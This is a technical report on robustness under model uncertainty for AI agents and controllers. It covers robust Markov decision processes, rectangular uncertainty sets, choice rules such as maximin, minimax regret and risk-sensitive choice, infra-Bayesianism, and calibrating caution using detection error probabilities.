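Computing $\mu$ is NP-hard in general (Lall, 2001, *Summary and conclusions*, a Stanford lecture), so no known method is fast on every large problem. Engineers compute bounds on $\mu$ instead. One upper bound comes from changing the units of measurement, which affects neither stability nor a separate gain error in each channel. If an engineer measures channel 1 in units a thousand times larger, the 250 in $T$ becomes 0.25 and the largest singular value falls to 0.64. The small-gain theorem then guarantees stability for separate gain errors up to 1.56, and even larger units bring that limit arbitrarily close to 2. NASA training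 material shows how to compute upper and lower bounds on $\mu$ with a few lines of code in standard software.

The designer cannot calculate which row of the table to use. In Recht's favourite example, an espresso machine, one controller might regulate the water's temperature and another its pressure. An engineer who tunes them one at a time could find good margins for each but miss how they affect each other.

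### Robust Markov decision processes

Most AI agents plan with transition probabilities instead of linear equations. The corresponding theory, *robust Markov decision processes*, goes back to 1973 according to Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Its modern form comes from two papers of 2005, one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the designer states a set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ of possible distributions over the next state. The agent then plans as if an adversary picked the worst member of the set after each action. (A worst-case objective is only one way to use a set.) The best guaranteed value satisfies the *robust Bellman equation*:

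$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s') \Big].$$

We can solve this equation by starting with any guess for $V$, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.95$ about 90 passes remove 99% of it.

Designers usually let $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ contain every distribution within some distance of the estimated one. The choice of distance determines what the adversary can do. Suppose a robot's model predicts that its next move will leave it on the path (worth 100) with probability 90%, on the verge (worth 90) with probability 10%, and never in the ditch (worth 0). The expected value is 99. The verge is 1 metre from the path, and the ditch is 4 metres beyond the verge.

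| Distance | What it measures | Radius | Worst expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | How much probability the adversary moves | 0.05 | 94.0 |
| KL divergence | How surprising the true outcomes would be under the model | 0.05 | 97.9 |
| Wasserstein | Probability moved times how far it moves | 0.1 m | 96.8 |

Total variation lets the adversary move 5% of the probability from the path straight into the ditch. With KL divergence, the adversary cannot use an outcome that has zero probability in the model, so the value stays above 90 however large the radius. With Wasserstein distance, the adversary can use the ditch, but moving probability farther uses up more of the radius, so the most efficient way to do damage is to push a robot that is already on the verge. A designer who suspects that the model wrongly gives some outcome zero probability should therefore avoid KL sets, or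 first give every outcome some probability.

The reliability of these guarantees depends on how likely the set is to contain the true model. Grand-Clément points out that when a designer builds the set from data, the policy achieves its guaranteed value with at least that probability.

### What rectangularity costs

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for every state and action. This gives the right answer if the set of possible errors is *rectangular*, meaning that any error in one place can occur together with any error elsewhere. In an *(s,a)-rectangular* set, errors are independent across all state-action pairs. An *s-rectangular* set lets errors for different actions in the same state depend on each other, but not errors in different states.

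A model's errors are often linked. Suppose a robot arm must complete ten different steps in a row, and there are too few records of each step to rule out a failure rate of 5%. In a rectangular set, the worst case is 5% at every step, so the arm's chance of completing all ten is $0.95^{10}$, or 60%. But records of whole runs may show that the ten rates average 2%, and a rectangular set cannot include a limit on the average. With that limit, the chance is $0.98^{10}$, or 82%, if every step has the same rate, and 81% in the worst case, where four steps fail at 5% and six never fail.

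The assumption can also change a decision. For example, a drone might fly at an airspeed of 10 metres per second to a point 10 kilometres away and back, in a steady wind of up to 5 metres per second along the route. A wind that slows it on the way out speeds it up on the way back, so the trip takes at most 44 minutes. A rectangular set allows a headwind in both directions, and the trip could then take 67 minutes. With a 50-minute battery, a planner using the rectangular set would refuse the flight, even though it is safe in any steady wind of that strength.

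A less obvious drawback of a larger set of models is that it can remove the guaranteed benefit of learning. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions without knowing which one earns a reward and which earns nothing. If the set contains only those two possible worlds, the agent can pick at random once, see the result, and choose correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, this guarantees 4.29 out of a possible 4.74. If the designer adds every world in between, the set includes one where both actions succeed half the time. Experience is useless there, and the guaranteed value drops to 2.37, which a policy without memory can also achieve. For any closed rectangular set that includes all mixtures of its members, some policy that ignores the past guarantees as much as any other, so standard robust optimization does not reward finding out which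 model is true.

### Why designers assume it anyway

Without rectangularity the planning problem is usually intractable. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem showed in 2013 that it is strongly NP-hard in general, and even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément presents a proof of this in which the agent earns a reward only in its home state, so the worst case keeps it away for as long as possible. A constraint that links the states makes the longest possible absence a tour that visits every other state exactly once, and deciding whether a network contains such a tour is NP-hard.

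If a designer applies the robust Bellman equation to a non-rectangular set, the result is the answer for the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The guaranteed value is valid but may be far too low. Grand-Clément proves that the equation is exact for every reward function, starting point and discount factor only if the set (with its mixtures filled in) is s-rectangular.

One set between the two extremes, called "lightning does not strike twice", limits how many times the world can depart from the nominal model. If the arm's nominal failure rate is 1% per step and at most three of the ten steps can be as bad as 5%, its chance of surviving all ten is at least about 80%. Planning stays tractable because the agent only has to count past departures. But it has to observe them to count them, and it cannot tell from a single failure whether the probability was 1% or 5%. A generalisation called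 *k-rectangularity* has the same weakness, and for some sets the number of cases to track becomes very large.

Another approach builds all the transition probabilities from a few shared factors that vary independently, but this gains little. When rewards do not depend on the next state, Grand-Clément shows that the resulting uncertainty set gives every memoryless policy the same worst-case value as its (s,a)-rectangular enlargement. When rewards do depend on the next state, evaluating a policy can be NP-hard even with only one factor.

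Work from 2026 allows non-rectangular sets, which bring other drawbacks. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) studies long-run performance when the hidden factors depend on one another. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) discusses a single error budget shared by all states, for which the regret bound is expected to worsen as the set moves further from the nearest rectangular one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) links reward errors across states by requiring the true reward to stay correlated with the one the agent sees.

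### When the true world is outside the set

None of these guarantees applies if the true world is not in the set. Optimisation can make this worse, because nothing makes it preserve a tolerance that the objective does not include.

*Highly Optimized Tolerance*, by Doyle and the physicist Jean Carlson, develops this idea in a model of forest fires. The forest is a 32×32 grid in which each cell holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands according to a known probability map and burns every tree connected to the cell it hits. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards. Planting one tree at a time, always where it raises the expected yield most, achieves yields above 0.9. On a large grid, random planting cannot do better than about 0.6. The optimised forest has many firebreaks where sparks are likely and few where they are rare.

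That forest copes very well with the sparks it was planned for, but a single tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through. If sparks start landing evenly across the grid, large fires become more common than small ones. A randomly planted forest yields much less, but small changes like these make no difference to it. A later paper, *Highly optimized tolerance and power laws in dense and sparse resource regimes*, calls systems like the planned forest "robust, yet fragile" because they withstand common disturbances but can collapse under rare ones or design flaws, even tiny ones.

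Carlson and Doyle stress that their forest is not a realistic model of anything, and it does not prove that every robust design has a hidden weakness. Still, in the control examples, guarding against one error also made the system more vulnerable to another. The controller for the wide range of $a$ lost most of its tolerance for a strong actuator, and in Doyle's LQG example, planning for larger disturbances made the system more sensitive to variation in its actuator's strength.

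Carlson and Doyle propose planting fewer trees than the optimum and accepting a somewhat lower yield. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* instead builds an aversion to large losses into the optimisation. This makes disastrous fires much rarer in the same model, and the paper argues that such designs are more robust. A designer can use either approach without knowing what is missing from the set.

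### Noticing a missing type of error

The most direct check is whether any model in the set could plausibly have produced what the system did. Suppose the set limits a step's failure rate to 5%, and the step fails four times in 20 attempts. At 5%, four or more failures would happen only 1.6% of the time, so the true rate is probably higher than the set allows. Patterns in the prediction errors are another sign that the set leaves out the truth. Tedrake notes that gusts of wind last much longer than the interval between a drone's control decisions. If a model treats wind as fresh random noise at every step, its errors will come in runs of the same sign. The usual repair, which Tedrake describes, is to pass the noise through a filter that makes it change slowly and include the filter in the model.

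These checks only find errors that have already occurred. To look for others, a designer can list everything that the model treats as exact and disturb each item slightly in simulation. The list should include zeros as well as nonzero values, such as channels that never leak, observations that never arrive late and transitions that never happen. In Recht's example, changing one zero in $\Delta$ to −0.004 would expose the problem. Carlson and Doyle similarly suggest recognising a highly optimised system by whether a small rearrangement radically changes its behaviour. These simulations cannot show that a disturbance will ever happen, but they show the designer which assumptions are worth measuring.

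### Sets for neural network models

Stating an uncertainty set is harder when the model is a neural network. Its individual weights have no physical meaning, so a range of weights doesn't usefully describe how the world might differ from the model. Some distances between predictions are also poor measures of error. If a network predicts a robot's next position with a spread of a fraction of a millimetre and is wrong by a centimetre, the total variation distance is close to its maximum of 1, just as it would be if the network had put the robot in another room. Wasserstein distance can distinguish these two errors. Much of the theory still covers simpler cases. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, proves its finite-sample guarantees for rectangular sets based on total variation and related divergences.

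*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) describes the set of models that agents trained on recorded data commonly use. It contains every plausible model that agrees with the data on the states and actions the data cover. For other states and actions, the data impose no limit, so the worst case there depends entirely on what the designer counts as plausible. In practice, researchers usually measure the uncertainty by how much several trained networks disagree, as in RENEW.

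Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines and data from only one of them. Their networks disagreed with each other roughly ten times as much about the machine without data. An agent penalized heavily enough for this disagreement therefore always plays the machine with data, even if the other pays better.

The shape of the set also depends on how the agent uses the networks. If it chooses the most pessimistic network anew at every step, the set is rectangular, and the worst case can include a headwind in both directions. If it runs a policy through each network from start to finish and compares the totals, errors in different states stay linked. Evaluating a policy this way takes only one batch of simulations per network. Finding the best policy is harder because, even with two possible models, its actions may need to depend on what has already happened. Neither method covers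 an error that all the networks share.

A more promising option is to describe errors through a few quantities that people understand. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* builds some of its uncertainty sets this way, deriving a family of transition distributions from uncertain parameters in the equations of motion, and describes these sets as narrower and less conservative. For a robot with a neural world model, the designer could vary the strength of its actions, the delay in its observations and the friction of the floor, and apply each variation to every network in the group. For an agent that operates a computer, the variations might include pages that load late, clicks that do not register and files that another program has changed. All of these errors are easy to simulate and persist realistically across states.

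Any list of model errors will be incomplete. The designer can therefore keep checking the agent's predictions while it runs, and hand control to a simple fallback policy when no model in the set explains the agent's observations. The fallback must not depend on the same mistaken assumption as those models.

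## Choosing the rule that weighs the possible models

Two designers can agree on which models belong in the uncertainty set and still choose different policies, because the set does not determine how much weight each model should get. The table gives invented payoffs for three candidate policies in the nominal model and two others that the data cannot rule out. Bold marks the best figure in each of the last four columns.

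| Policy | Nominal model | Second model | Third model | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Average with weights 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | Average with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 55 | **90.5** | 74.0 |
| B | 90 | 68 | 40 | 40 | **15** | 84.2 | **75.6** |
| C | 60 | 58 | 55 | **55** | 40 | 59.5 | 58.6 |

An agent that optimises in the nominal model takes A, which earns nothing if the third model is true. An agent that uses *maximin*, or worst-case choice, takes C, the policy whose worst payoff is highest. An agent that uses *minimax regret* takes B, the policy whose largest regret is smallest. B is never more than 15 points behind the best policy for whichever model is true.

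*Bayesian averaging* gives each model a probability and takes the policy with the highest average payoff. Domain randomisation is a form of it. Here the choice is A if the designer mostly trusts the nominal model and B if the designer trusts it less. The probabilities don't have to be precise. If the first two models keep the ratio 0.8 to 0.15, B has the highest average whenever the third model's probability is between about 18% and 64%, so a rough estimate such as "perhaps a third" is enough to choose B.

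Maximin needs no probabilities, but it also ignores them when they are available. Choosing C over B gives up 30 points in the nominal model to gain 15 in the third. A maximin agent would choose C even if the third model had a one in a million chance of being true.

A different drawback of minimax regret is that adding a policy the agent won't choose can change which one it does choose. Suppose someone adds a policy D that earns 90 in the third model and nothing in the other two. D's largest regret is 100, so the agent won't choose it. But the best payoff in the third model is now 90, which raises B's largest regret to 50 while C's stays at 40. The agent therefore switches from B to C. A planner that compares the candidates its search happens to generate could switch merely because they included a policy like D.

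Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that a robust choice can legitimately depend on which other options are available, although he does not defend minimax regret itself. His example is a version of Pascal's wager with many rival gods, each of whom rewards only his own followers. A secular life scores −10 if one of the gods exists and 0 if none does. A religious life scores 9 under the right god, −11 under a wrong one and −1 if there is no god. With no evidence to favour any of the $m$ faiths, the chooser might as well pick one at random, which gives an expected score of $-11 + 20/m$ if a god exists. With more than 20 faiths, that is below −10, so the secular life is better whether or not a god exists. The argument would not apply if only one faith were available.

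### Risk-sensitive choice

Maximin amounts to letting an imaginary opponent pick the true model after seeing the policy. A milder rule starts from the designer's probabilities $p_i$ and charges the opponent for changing them. The opponent may substitute any probabilities $q_i$, but pays $\theta$ times the KL divergence between the two. If $V_i$ is the policy's payoff in model $i$, the policy's score is

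$$\min_q \Big[\sum_i q_i V_i + \theta \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}\Big].$$

To solve this, let

$$Z = \sum_i p_i e^{-V_i/\theta} \quad\text{and}\quad q^\star_i = \frac{p_i e^{-V_i/\theta}}{Z}.$$

Taking logarithms of $q^\star_i$ gives $V_i = -\theta \log(q^\star_i/p_i) - \theta \log Z$. Substituting this for $V_i$ turns the expression in brackets into

$$-\theta \log Z + \theta \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{q^\star_i}.$$

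The remaining sum is the KL divergence between $q$ and $q^\star$, which is zero if they are equal and positive otherwise. The opponent's best choice is therefore $q^\star$, and the score is

$$-\theta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-V/\theta}\big],$$

where the expectation uses the designer's original probabilities. Choosing the policy with the highest score is called *risk-sensitive* choice. With the weights 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the scores are as follows.

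| Policy | Plain average | θ = 20 | θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **90.5** | 56.3 | 15.0 |
| B | 84.2 | **77.6** | 54.9 |
| C | 59.5 | 59.4 | **59.3** |

At $\theta = 20$, an opponent facing policy A raises the third model's probability from 5% to 83%. A large $\theta$ penalizes such changes heavily, so the score approaches the plain average. As $\theta$ approaches zero, the score approaches the worst payoff among the models with positive probability. A model to which the designer gave zero probability doesn't affect the score at any $\theta$.

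Ranking policies by this score gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility with the utility function $-e^{-V/\theta}$, a standard choice for someone who dislikes risk. So a designer who trusts the probabilities but fears large losses makes the same choices as one who doesn't quite trust the probabilities.

QuantEcon's *Robustness*, a lecture based on work by the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, applies the idea to linear-quadratic problems. The opponent chooses the shock in each period and incurs a penalty of $\theta$ times the shock's square. In the lecture, the opponent is a device for finding a policy that works well across many models, and the decision maker doesn't have to believe that the opponent exists.

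The policy still protects better against some errors than others. In the room heater example from the start of the report, the most damaging shocks prolong existing deviations, so setting $\theta = 3$ raises the best response from 0.525 to 0.69 units of power per degree. This stronger response makes overshooting more likely if the heater is stronger than modelled. The room temperature now becomes unstable when the heater is 2.7 times as strong as modelled, compared with 3.6 times under the ordinary policy.

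### The case for worst-case rules

The main argument for worst-case rules is that an agent may have no good basis for choosing one set of probabilities over another. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) begins with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and urn B holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays \$100. People typically don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer betting on urn A. No single probability can explain this, because indifference between the colours implies a 50% chance of each in both urns.

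Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people have too little information about urn B to form one prior, so they consider a set of priors and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility. This rule is called *maxmin expected utility*. If someone thinks the share of black balls in urn B could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and values money in proportion to its amount, a bet on either colour is worth \$30 to them. The same bet on urn A is worth \$50.

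Their theorem, which Gilboa and Schmeidler published in a journal in 1989, derives the rule from axioms about preferences. Most of the axioms are standard, such as that a person can rank all the options consistently and prefers an option that is better in every situation. The two unusual ones concern mixtures:

- *Certainty independence* requires that mixing two options with the same sure prize leaves their ranking unchanged. The classical axiom requires this for mixing with any third option, including an uncertain one.
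- *Uncertainty aversion* requires that someone who is indifferent between two options never ranks a mixture of them lower. For example, tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B gives exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. The mixture is worth \$50, although each bet alone is worth \$30.

The classical axiom rules out any benefit from this kind of hedging. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences satisfy their weaker axioms exactly when the maxmin rule represents those preferences for some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors.

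Maxmin expected utility reduces to maximin if the set contains every possible weighting of the models, and to Bayesian averaging if it contains only one. In the payoff table, an agent that cannot decide between the two weightings would value A at 74.0, B at 75.6 and C at 58.6, and so choose B.

The theorem shows that the rule is coherent, but it does not specify which priors an agent should include. Nehring adds that such theorems redescribe behaviour without explaining it. Someone might avoid urn B because the information is unreliable or simply because they dislike unfamiliar bets, and the axioms cannot distinguish these reasons.

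### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians would express an agent's doubts about its model as probabilities, as with the strong heater in the first section. In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), the economist Christopher Sims accepts worst-case calculations as a shortcut for constructing a prior, but not as an improvement on Bayesian decisions. He recommends comparing the prior that a worst-case choice implies with what the decision maker believes, and discarding the result if that prior makes no sense.

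In the payoff table, Policy C has the highest average only if the third model's probability is at least 40%, however the other two models share the rest. If those two keep the ratio 0.8 to 0.15, the third model's probability must be above 64%. A designer who considers the third model unlikely has a good reason to reject C.

Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, ran this check on four models that the European Central Bank used. The worst-case policy reduced expected performance only moderately, but the priors that would justify it were weighted heavily towards one of the four models. A worst-case policy can therefore give up fairly little expected performance and still depend on beliefs that few people would accept if someone stated them openly.

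Sims also warns that an agent that applies the rule afresh to each decision can accept a certain loss. Suppose it owns one ticket that pays \$100 if the ball from urn B is black and another that pays \$100 if it is red. The agent values each ticket separately at \$30, so it will sell each for \$31. Together the tickets guaranteed \$100, but the agent has sold them for \$62. An agent that evaluated both sales together would refuse, so the rule is safest when the agent applies it to a whole policy at once.

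Sims also criticizes the choice of uncertainty set. The robust monetary policy papers he reviewed protected against small errors in the coefficients of approximate models. They ignored larger uncertainties, such as whether inflation affects long-run output and what happens when interest rates cannot fall below zero. The second omission mattered in 2008, when the US Federal Reserve cut its main rate almost to zero. Sims worries that calling a policy robust distracts people from the errors its designers left out. But a Bayesian with a narrow prior can make the same mistake, so his criticism is a stronger reason to improve the set of models than to adopt any particular rule.

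### Refusing free information

Maxmin expected utility has a harder problem when the agent learns something between decisions. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses the example of an urn with 40 black balls and 80 others that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent knows that the probability of drawing black is 1/3, but the probability of drawing red could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

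In one version of their example, the agent wins 10 if the ball is yellow. Otherwise, it wins 10 if it correctly guesses whether the ball is black or red. If it plans to guess red, it wins when the ball is red or yellow, which has a probability of exactly 2/3, so the plan is worth 6.67. The agent prefers this to planning to guess black, which is worth only 3.33 in the worst case because the probability that the ball is black or yellow could be as low as 1/3.

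Now suppose the agent learns that the ball is not yellow before it guesses. If it updates every prior by Bayes' rule, the probability of black is between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of red is between 0 and 2/3. The worst-case value is now 3.33 for guessing black and 0 for guessing red, so the agent switches to black. By its original standard, it has replaced a plan worth 6.67 with one worth 3.33.

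An agent that expected this switch would pay up to 3.33 to avoid the information. An agent that did not expect it could do even worse. It might turn down a free bet on "black or yellow" and pay a small fee to play this game instead, intending to guess red. After switching to black, it would hold the same bet it had turned down but would have paid the fee, so it would earn less whatever the colour of the ball. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that a rational person should be embarrassed by such choices.

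Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these examples reflect a basic trade-off. An agent can have only two of the following three properties:

- complete freedom in its attitude to unknown probabilities
- *dynamic consistency*, which means that it carries out the plan it originally considered best
- *consequentialism*, which means that it judges its options only by what can still happen.

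In his view, an agent that refuses information gives it up in order to commit to a plan, since information can never hurt an agent that can already bind itself to one. In a variant of the example where the information is useful, it raises the guaranteed value from 3.33 to 6.67 for an agent that can commit, but adds nothing for an agent that can't.

Commitment is often easier for a machine than for a person. A designer can compute a complete policy before deployment and have the agent follow it, which preserves the original guarantee. That guarantee may not hold if the agent replans after each observation.

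Rectangular sets, which the previous section introduced for robust planning, also prevent the switch. But the smallest suitable set here has to allow any probability of black from 1/9 to 1, even though the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are black. Guessing red then has a guaranteed value of 0, so the agent plans from the start to guess black and can guarantee only 3.33.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that the typical choices in Ellsberg's urn problem come from a habit that makes sense in everyday life, where the person offering a bet may know more or be able to rig the odds. That would support worst-case reasoning against real opponents, but not when betting on an urn with no opponent involved. But they acknowledge in their *Rejoinder* (2009) that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them, so critics of worst-case rules have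 no general solution to the problem that motivated those rules.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing *infra-Bayesianism* in 2020 as a theory of learning for agents much smaller than the world they act in. Guarantees for learning agents usually assume *realizability*, meaning that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) argues that this assumption is unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, which is far more complex than the agent.

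They solve this by making each hypothesis a convex set of probability distributions instead of a single distribution. A hypothesis can then be true without being complete. For example, a household robot might predict its own movements with precise probabilities but only narrow down what people might do. The agent judges an action by its lowest expected reward over the set, as in maxmin expected utility.

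#### The update rule

Infra-Bayesianism avoids the switch in the urn example by updating differently. When the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it keeps the original probabilities of black and red without rescaling each prior separately. It then adds the expected winnings from yellow as a constant. If the probability of red is $r$, the probability of yellow is $\tfrac23 - r$, so the two guesses are worth

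$$\text{black: } \min_r \Big[\tfrac{10}{3} + 10\big(\tfrac23 - r\big)\Big] = 3.33, \qquad \text{red: } \min_r \Big[10r + 10\big(\tfrac23 - r\big)\Big] = 6.67.$$

The two plans have the same values as they had at the beginning, apart from a final rescaling that does not change their order, so the agent still guesses red. It is dynamically consistent without any outside commitment.

In exchange, the agent gives up consequentialism, because its choice after learning that the ball is not yellow depends on what it would have won from a yellow ball. If yellow had paid nothing, the constant would be zero and the same observation would lead the agent to guess black. Al-Najjar and Weinstein make this objection to a similar proposal by Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff, arguing that only facts should change beliefs. The rule also requires the agent to keep track of what it would have earned in situations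 that did not occur.

#### Regret bounds

Appel and Kosoy study an agent that makes $T$ decisions without knowing which of its hypotheses are true. They measure cumulative regret against the reward that the agent could have guaranteed if it had known a true hypothesis $M$:

$$T \max_a \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_\mu[\text{reward}] \;-\; \text{expected total reward},$$

where $M(a)$ is the set of distributions that $M$ allows after action $a$. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret does about as well as the most favourable of them guarantees, or better. If one true hypothesis guarantees an average reward of 0.3 and another guarantees 0.7, the agent must eventually earn about 0.7. Its pessimism is therefore limited to what it cannot learn to predict.

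An agent that has learned the right set can still overestimate rewards. Suppose a true hypothesis implies that an action's reward is at least 0.7, and the reward is in fact 0.8. A prediction of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but too high. Appel and Kosoy's learning algorithm works like a prediction market in which each hypothesis has a bettor. They add a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the market overestimates the reward, which keeps the market from overestimating it for long.

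For robust Markov decision processes with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, they prove a regret bound of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ over $T$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. Halving the bound on average regret per episode now takes about four times as many episodes instead of eight. But the new bound grows faster with the number of states. On the same reward scale and ignoring constants and logarithms, it is lower than the earlier bound only after about $S^7A$ episodes, or 40 million for a problem with ten states and four actions. For robust linear bandits, a simpler problem in which the state doesn't change, they reduce the regret bound's dependence on the number of dimensions $Z$ from $Z^2$ to $Z$.

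The algorithm for Markov decision processes is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve the same growth in $T$. The guarantee still requires at least one true hypothesis in the agent's collection, which is much easier to satisfy than ordinary realizability, but a hypothesis vague enough to be safely true may guarantee almost nothing. The bounds also assume that the same limits on the world apply in every round, so no mistake can permanently reduce what the agent can achieve later. An agent that can destroy its equipment or lose its owner's savings needs protection that these bounds do not provide.

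### Which rule to use

Bayesian averaging is a sensible default when the designer can give rough probabilities. It rewards learning and does not lead to the reversals in the urn example. The designer should vary the probabilities over a plausible range and see whether the choice changes. If the third model's probability could be anywhere from 20% to 50% and the other two keep their ratio, B is the right choice throughout, so the designer does not need a more exact figure. If the range is 5% to 25%, the choice between A and B depends on where in that range the probability falls, and more evidence about the third model would be valuable.

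Risk-sensitive choice suits a designer who has rough probabilities and considers one large loss worse than several small ones with the same total. It is also useful when the probabilities are reasonable but not fully reliable.

Maximin is appropriate when an opponent can respond to the agent's policy, as when attackers look for weaknesses in an agent that handles email. It also makes sense when failure is so harmful that no gain elsewhere could make up for it. Even then, the designer can often set a minimum standard instead of maximising the worst payoff. If any payoff below 30 is unacceptable, the designer can reject A and choose whichever of B and C has the higher average. B has the higher average with both sets of weights, and it scores 30 points more than C if the nominal model is right.

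Minimax regret is most useful when nobody can defend a set of probabilities and the designer has a fixed list of serious alternatives. Fujinami and colleagues used it for their robust controller. They measured regret against the best controller for each possible system, so the result didn't depend on an arbitrary list of candidates. When a search generates the candidates, the designer should check whether removing a few poor ones changes the choice.

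Infra-Bayesianism may eventually offer a better foundation for agents that must learn about a world they cannot fully model, but for now it is mainly a theory. All of these rules assume that the payoffs measure what the designer wants. Quantilizers, which choose at random from the better options instead of always taking the best, address the separate problem of a wrong objective.

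## Setting how much modelled performance to give up

Robust methods have a parameter that sets how robust they are. In risk-sensitive choice it is $\theta$, the penalty on an imaginary opponent for distorting the model, and for an uncertainty set it is the radius. At one extreme the method returns the policy that is optimal in the nominal model, and at the other it may prepare for events that nobody considers plausible. For example, *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) builds uncertainty sets for Markov decision processes from statistical tests. Its highest setting admits every distribution over next states, so the agent plans as if each action led to the worst possible state.

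The best setting is often between the extremes. *Ambiguous Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2021) studies how to learn sequences of medical treatments when several models could have produced the data. Its methods have a pessimism level that runs from 0, where only the best case counts, to 1, where only the worst case counts. Regret was lowest at about 0.25 for all four methods tested, which supports a moderate setting that leans towards optimism.

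### Guarding against what the data cannot rule out

One way to limit caution is to guard only against models that cannot be reliably distinguished from the nominal one using the available data. *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) measures how hard models are to distinguish with *detection error probabilities*. Suppose the nominal model and an alternative are equally likely to have produced the data, and a statistician picks whichever model makes the data more probable. The detection error probability is the chance of picking the wrong one. It is 50% if the two models make identical predictions; otherwise, it falls towards zero as data accumulate.

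The calculation is easy when both models predict independent, normally distributed observations with a standard deviation of 1, and their means differ by $\delta$. The statistician picks the model whose mean is closer to the sample average. After $n$ observations that average has a standard error of $1/\sqrt n$, so the halfway point between the two means is $\delta\sqrt n/2$ standard errors from either of them. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

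$$\text{detection error} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta\sqrt n}{2}\right).$$

For a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, the detection error is 16% after 100 observations and 2% after 400. A designer who guards against every shift whose detection error is at least 10% should allow for shifts of up to 0.26 standard deviations after 100 observations, but only 0.13 after 400. The uncertainty set should therefore shrink as data arrive.

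To set $\theta$ this way, the designer computes the robust policy for some value of $\theta$ and the worst-case model the opponent would choose against it. The designer then simulates data from the nominal and worst-case models to estimate how often the statistician would confuse them, and adjusts $\theta$ until this error rate reaches a chosen threshold, commonly 10% or 20%.

In the room heater example, the opponent's most damaging shock is proportional to the current deviation, so the worst-case model is a room that keeps more than the nominal 90% of a deviation from one hour to the next. The table assumes hourly readings and random shocks of about one degree.

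| θ | Power per degree | Share of a deviation that the worst-case room keeps | Detection error after 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.525 | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.57 | 96% | 38% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 103% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.69 | 114% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 134% | 1% |

With a 10% threshold, 100 hours of readings justify $\theta = 3$. After 400 hours, the detection error at that setting is only about 0.5%, so the designer should raise $\theta$ to a little over 5. Leaving $\theta$ at 3 would give up modelled performance to protect against a room that the data have already ruled out.

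*Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing* applies the same idea to data not yet collected. The designer imagines testing the model at some future date, and the set contains every alternative that this test could not detect with enough power. In the Gaussian case, a one-sided test with 5% false alarms and 80% power after 100 observations can detect shifts of 0.25 or more, so the set would extend to 0.25. A designer may find a false alarm rate and a test date easier to defend than a radius.

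The detection error doesn't measure how much harm a modelling error would cause. In Doyle's counterexample, an actuator 0.09% too strong makes the system unstable, and few datasets would reveal so small an error. Even a very small uncertainty set can therefore require a very different policy. A model can also be hard to rule out without being plausible, so Sims's advice to check what beliefs a robust policy implies still applies. The method's most serious limitation is that it assumes the agent will act in the same world that produced the data. If someone replaces the windows afterwards, the old readings don't show how the room now behaves.

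### The price of robustness

The detection approach limits protection by what the data show. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim instead asked how much protection a given loss of performance can buy, in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). Suppose someone fills a knapsack with the most valuable items that stay within a weight limit $W$. Item $i$ has a nominal weight $\hat w_i$ but could weigh up to $d_i$ more or less. Preparing for every item to be as heavy as possible is safe but wasteful. Bertsimas and Sim let the designer choose a *protection budget* $\Gamma$, the number of items that can be at their heaviest at once. If $x_i$ is 1 for items in the knapsack and 0 for the rest, the constraint becomes

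$$\sum_i \hat w_i x_i \;+\; \max_{|S|\le\Gamma}\, \sum_{i\in S} d_i x_i \;\le\; W,$$

where $S$ is the set of items at their heaviest. (A fractional $\Gamma$ lets one more item deviate part of the way.)

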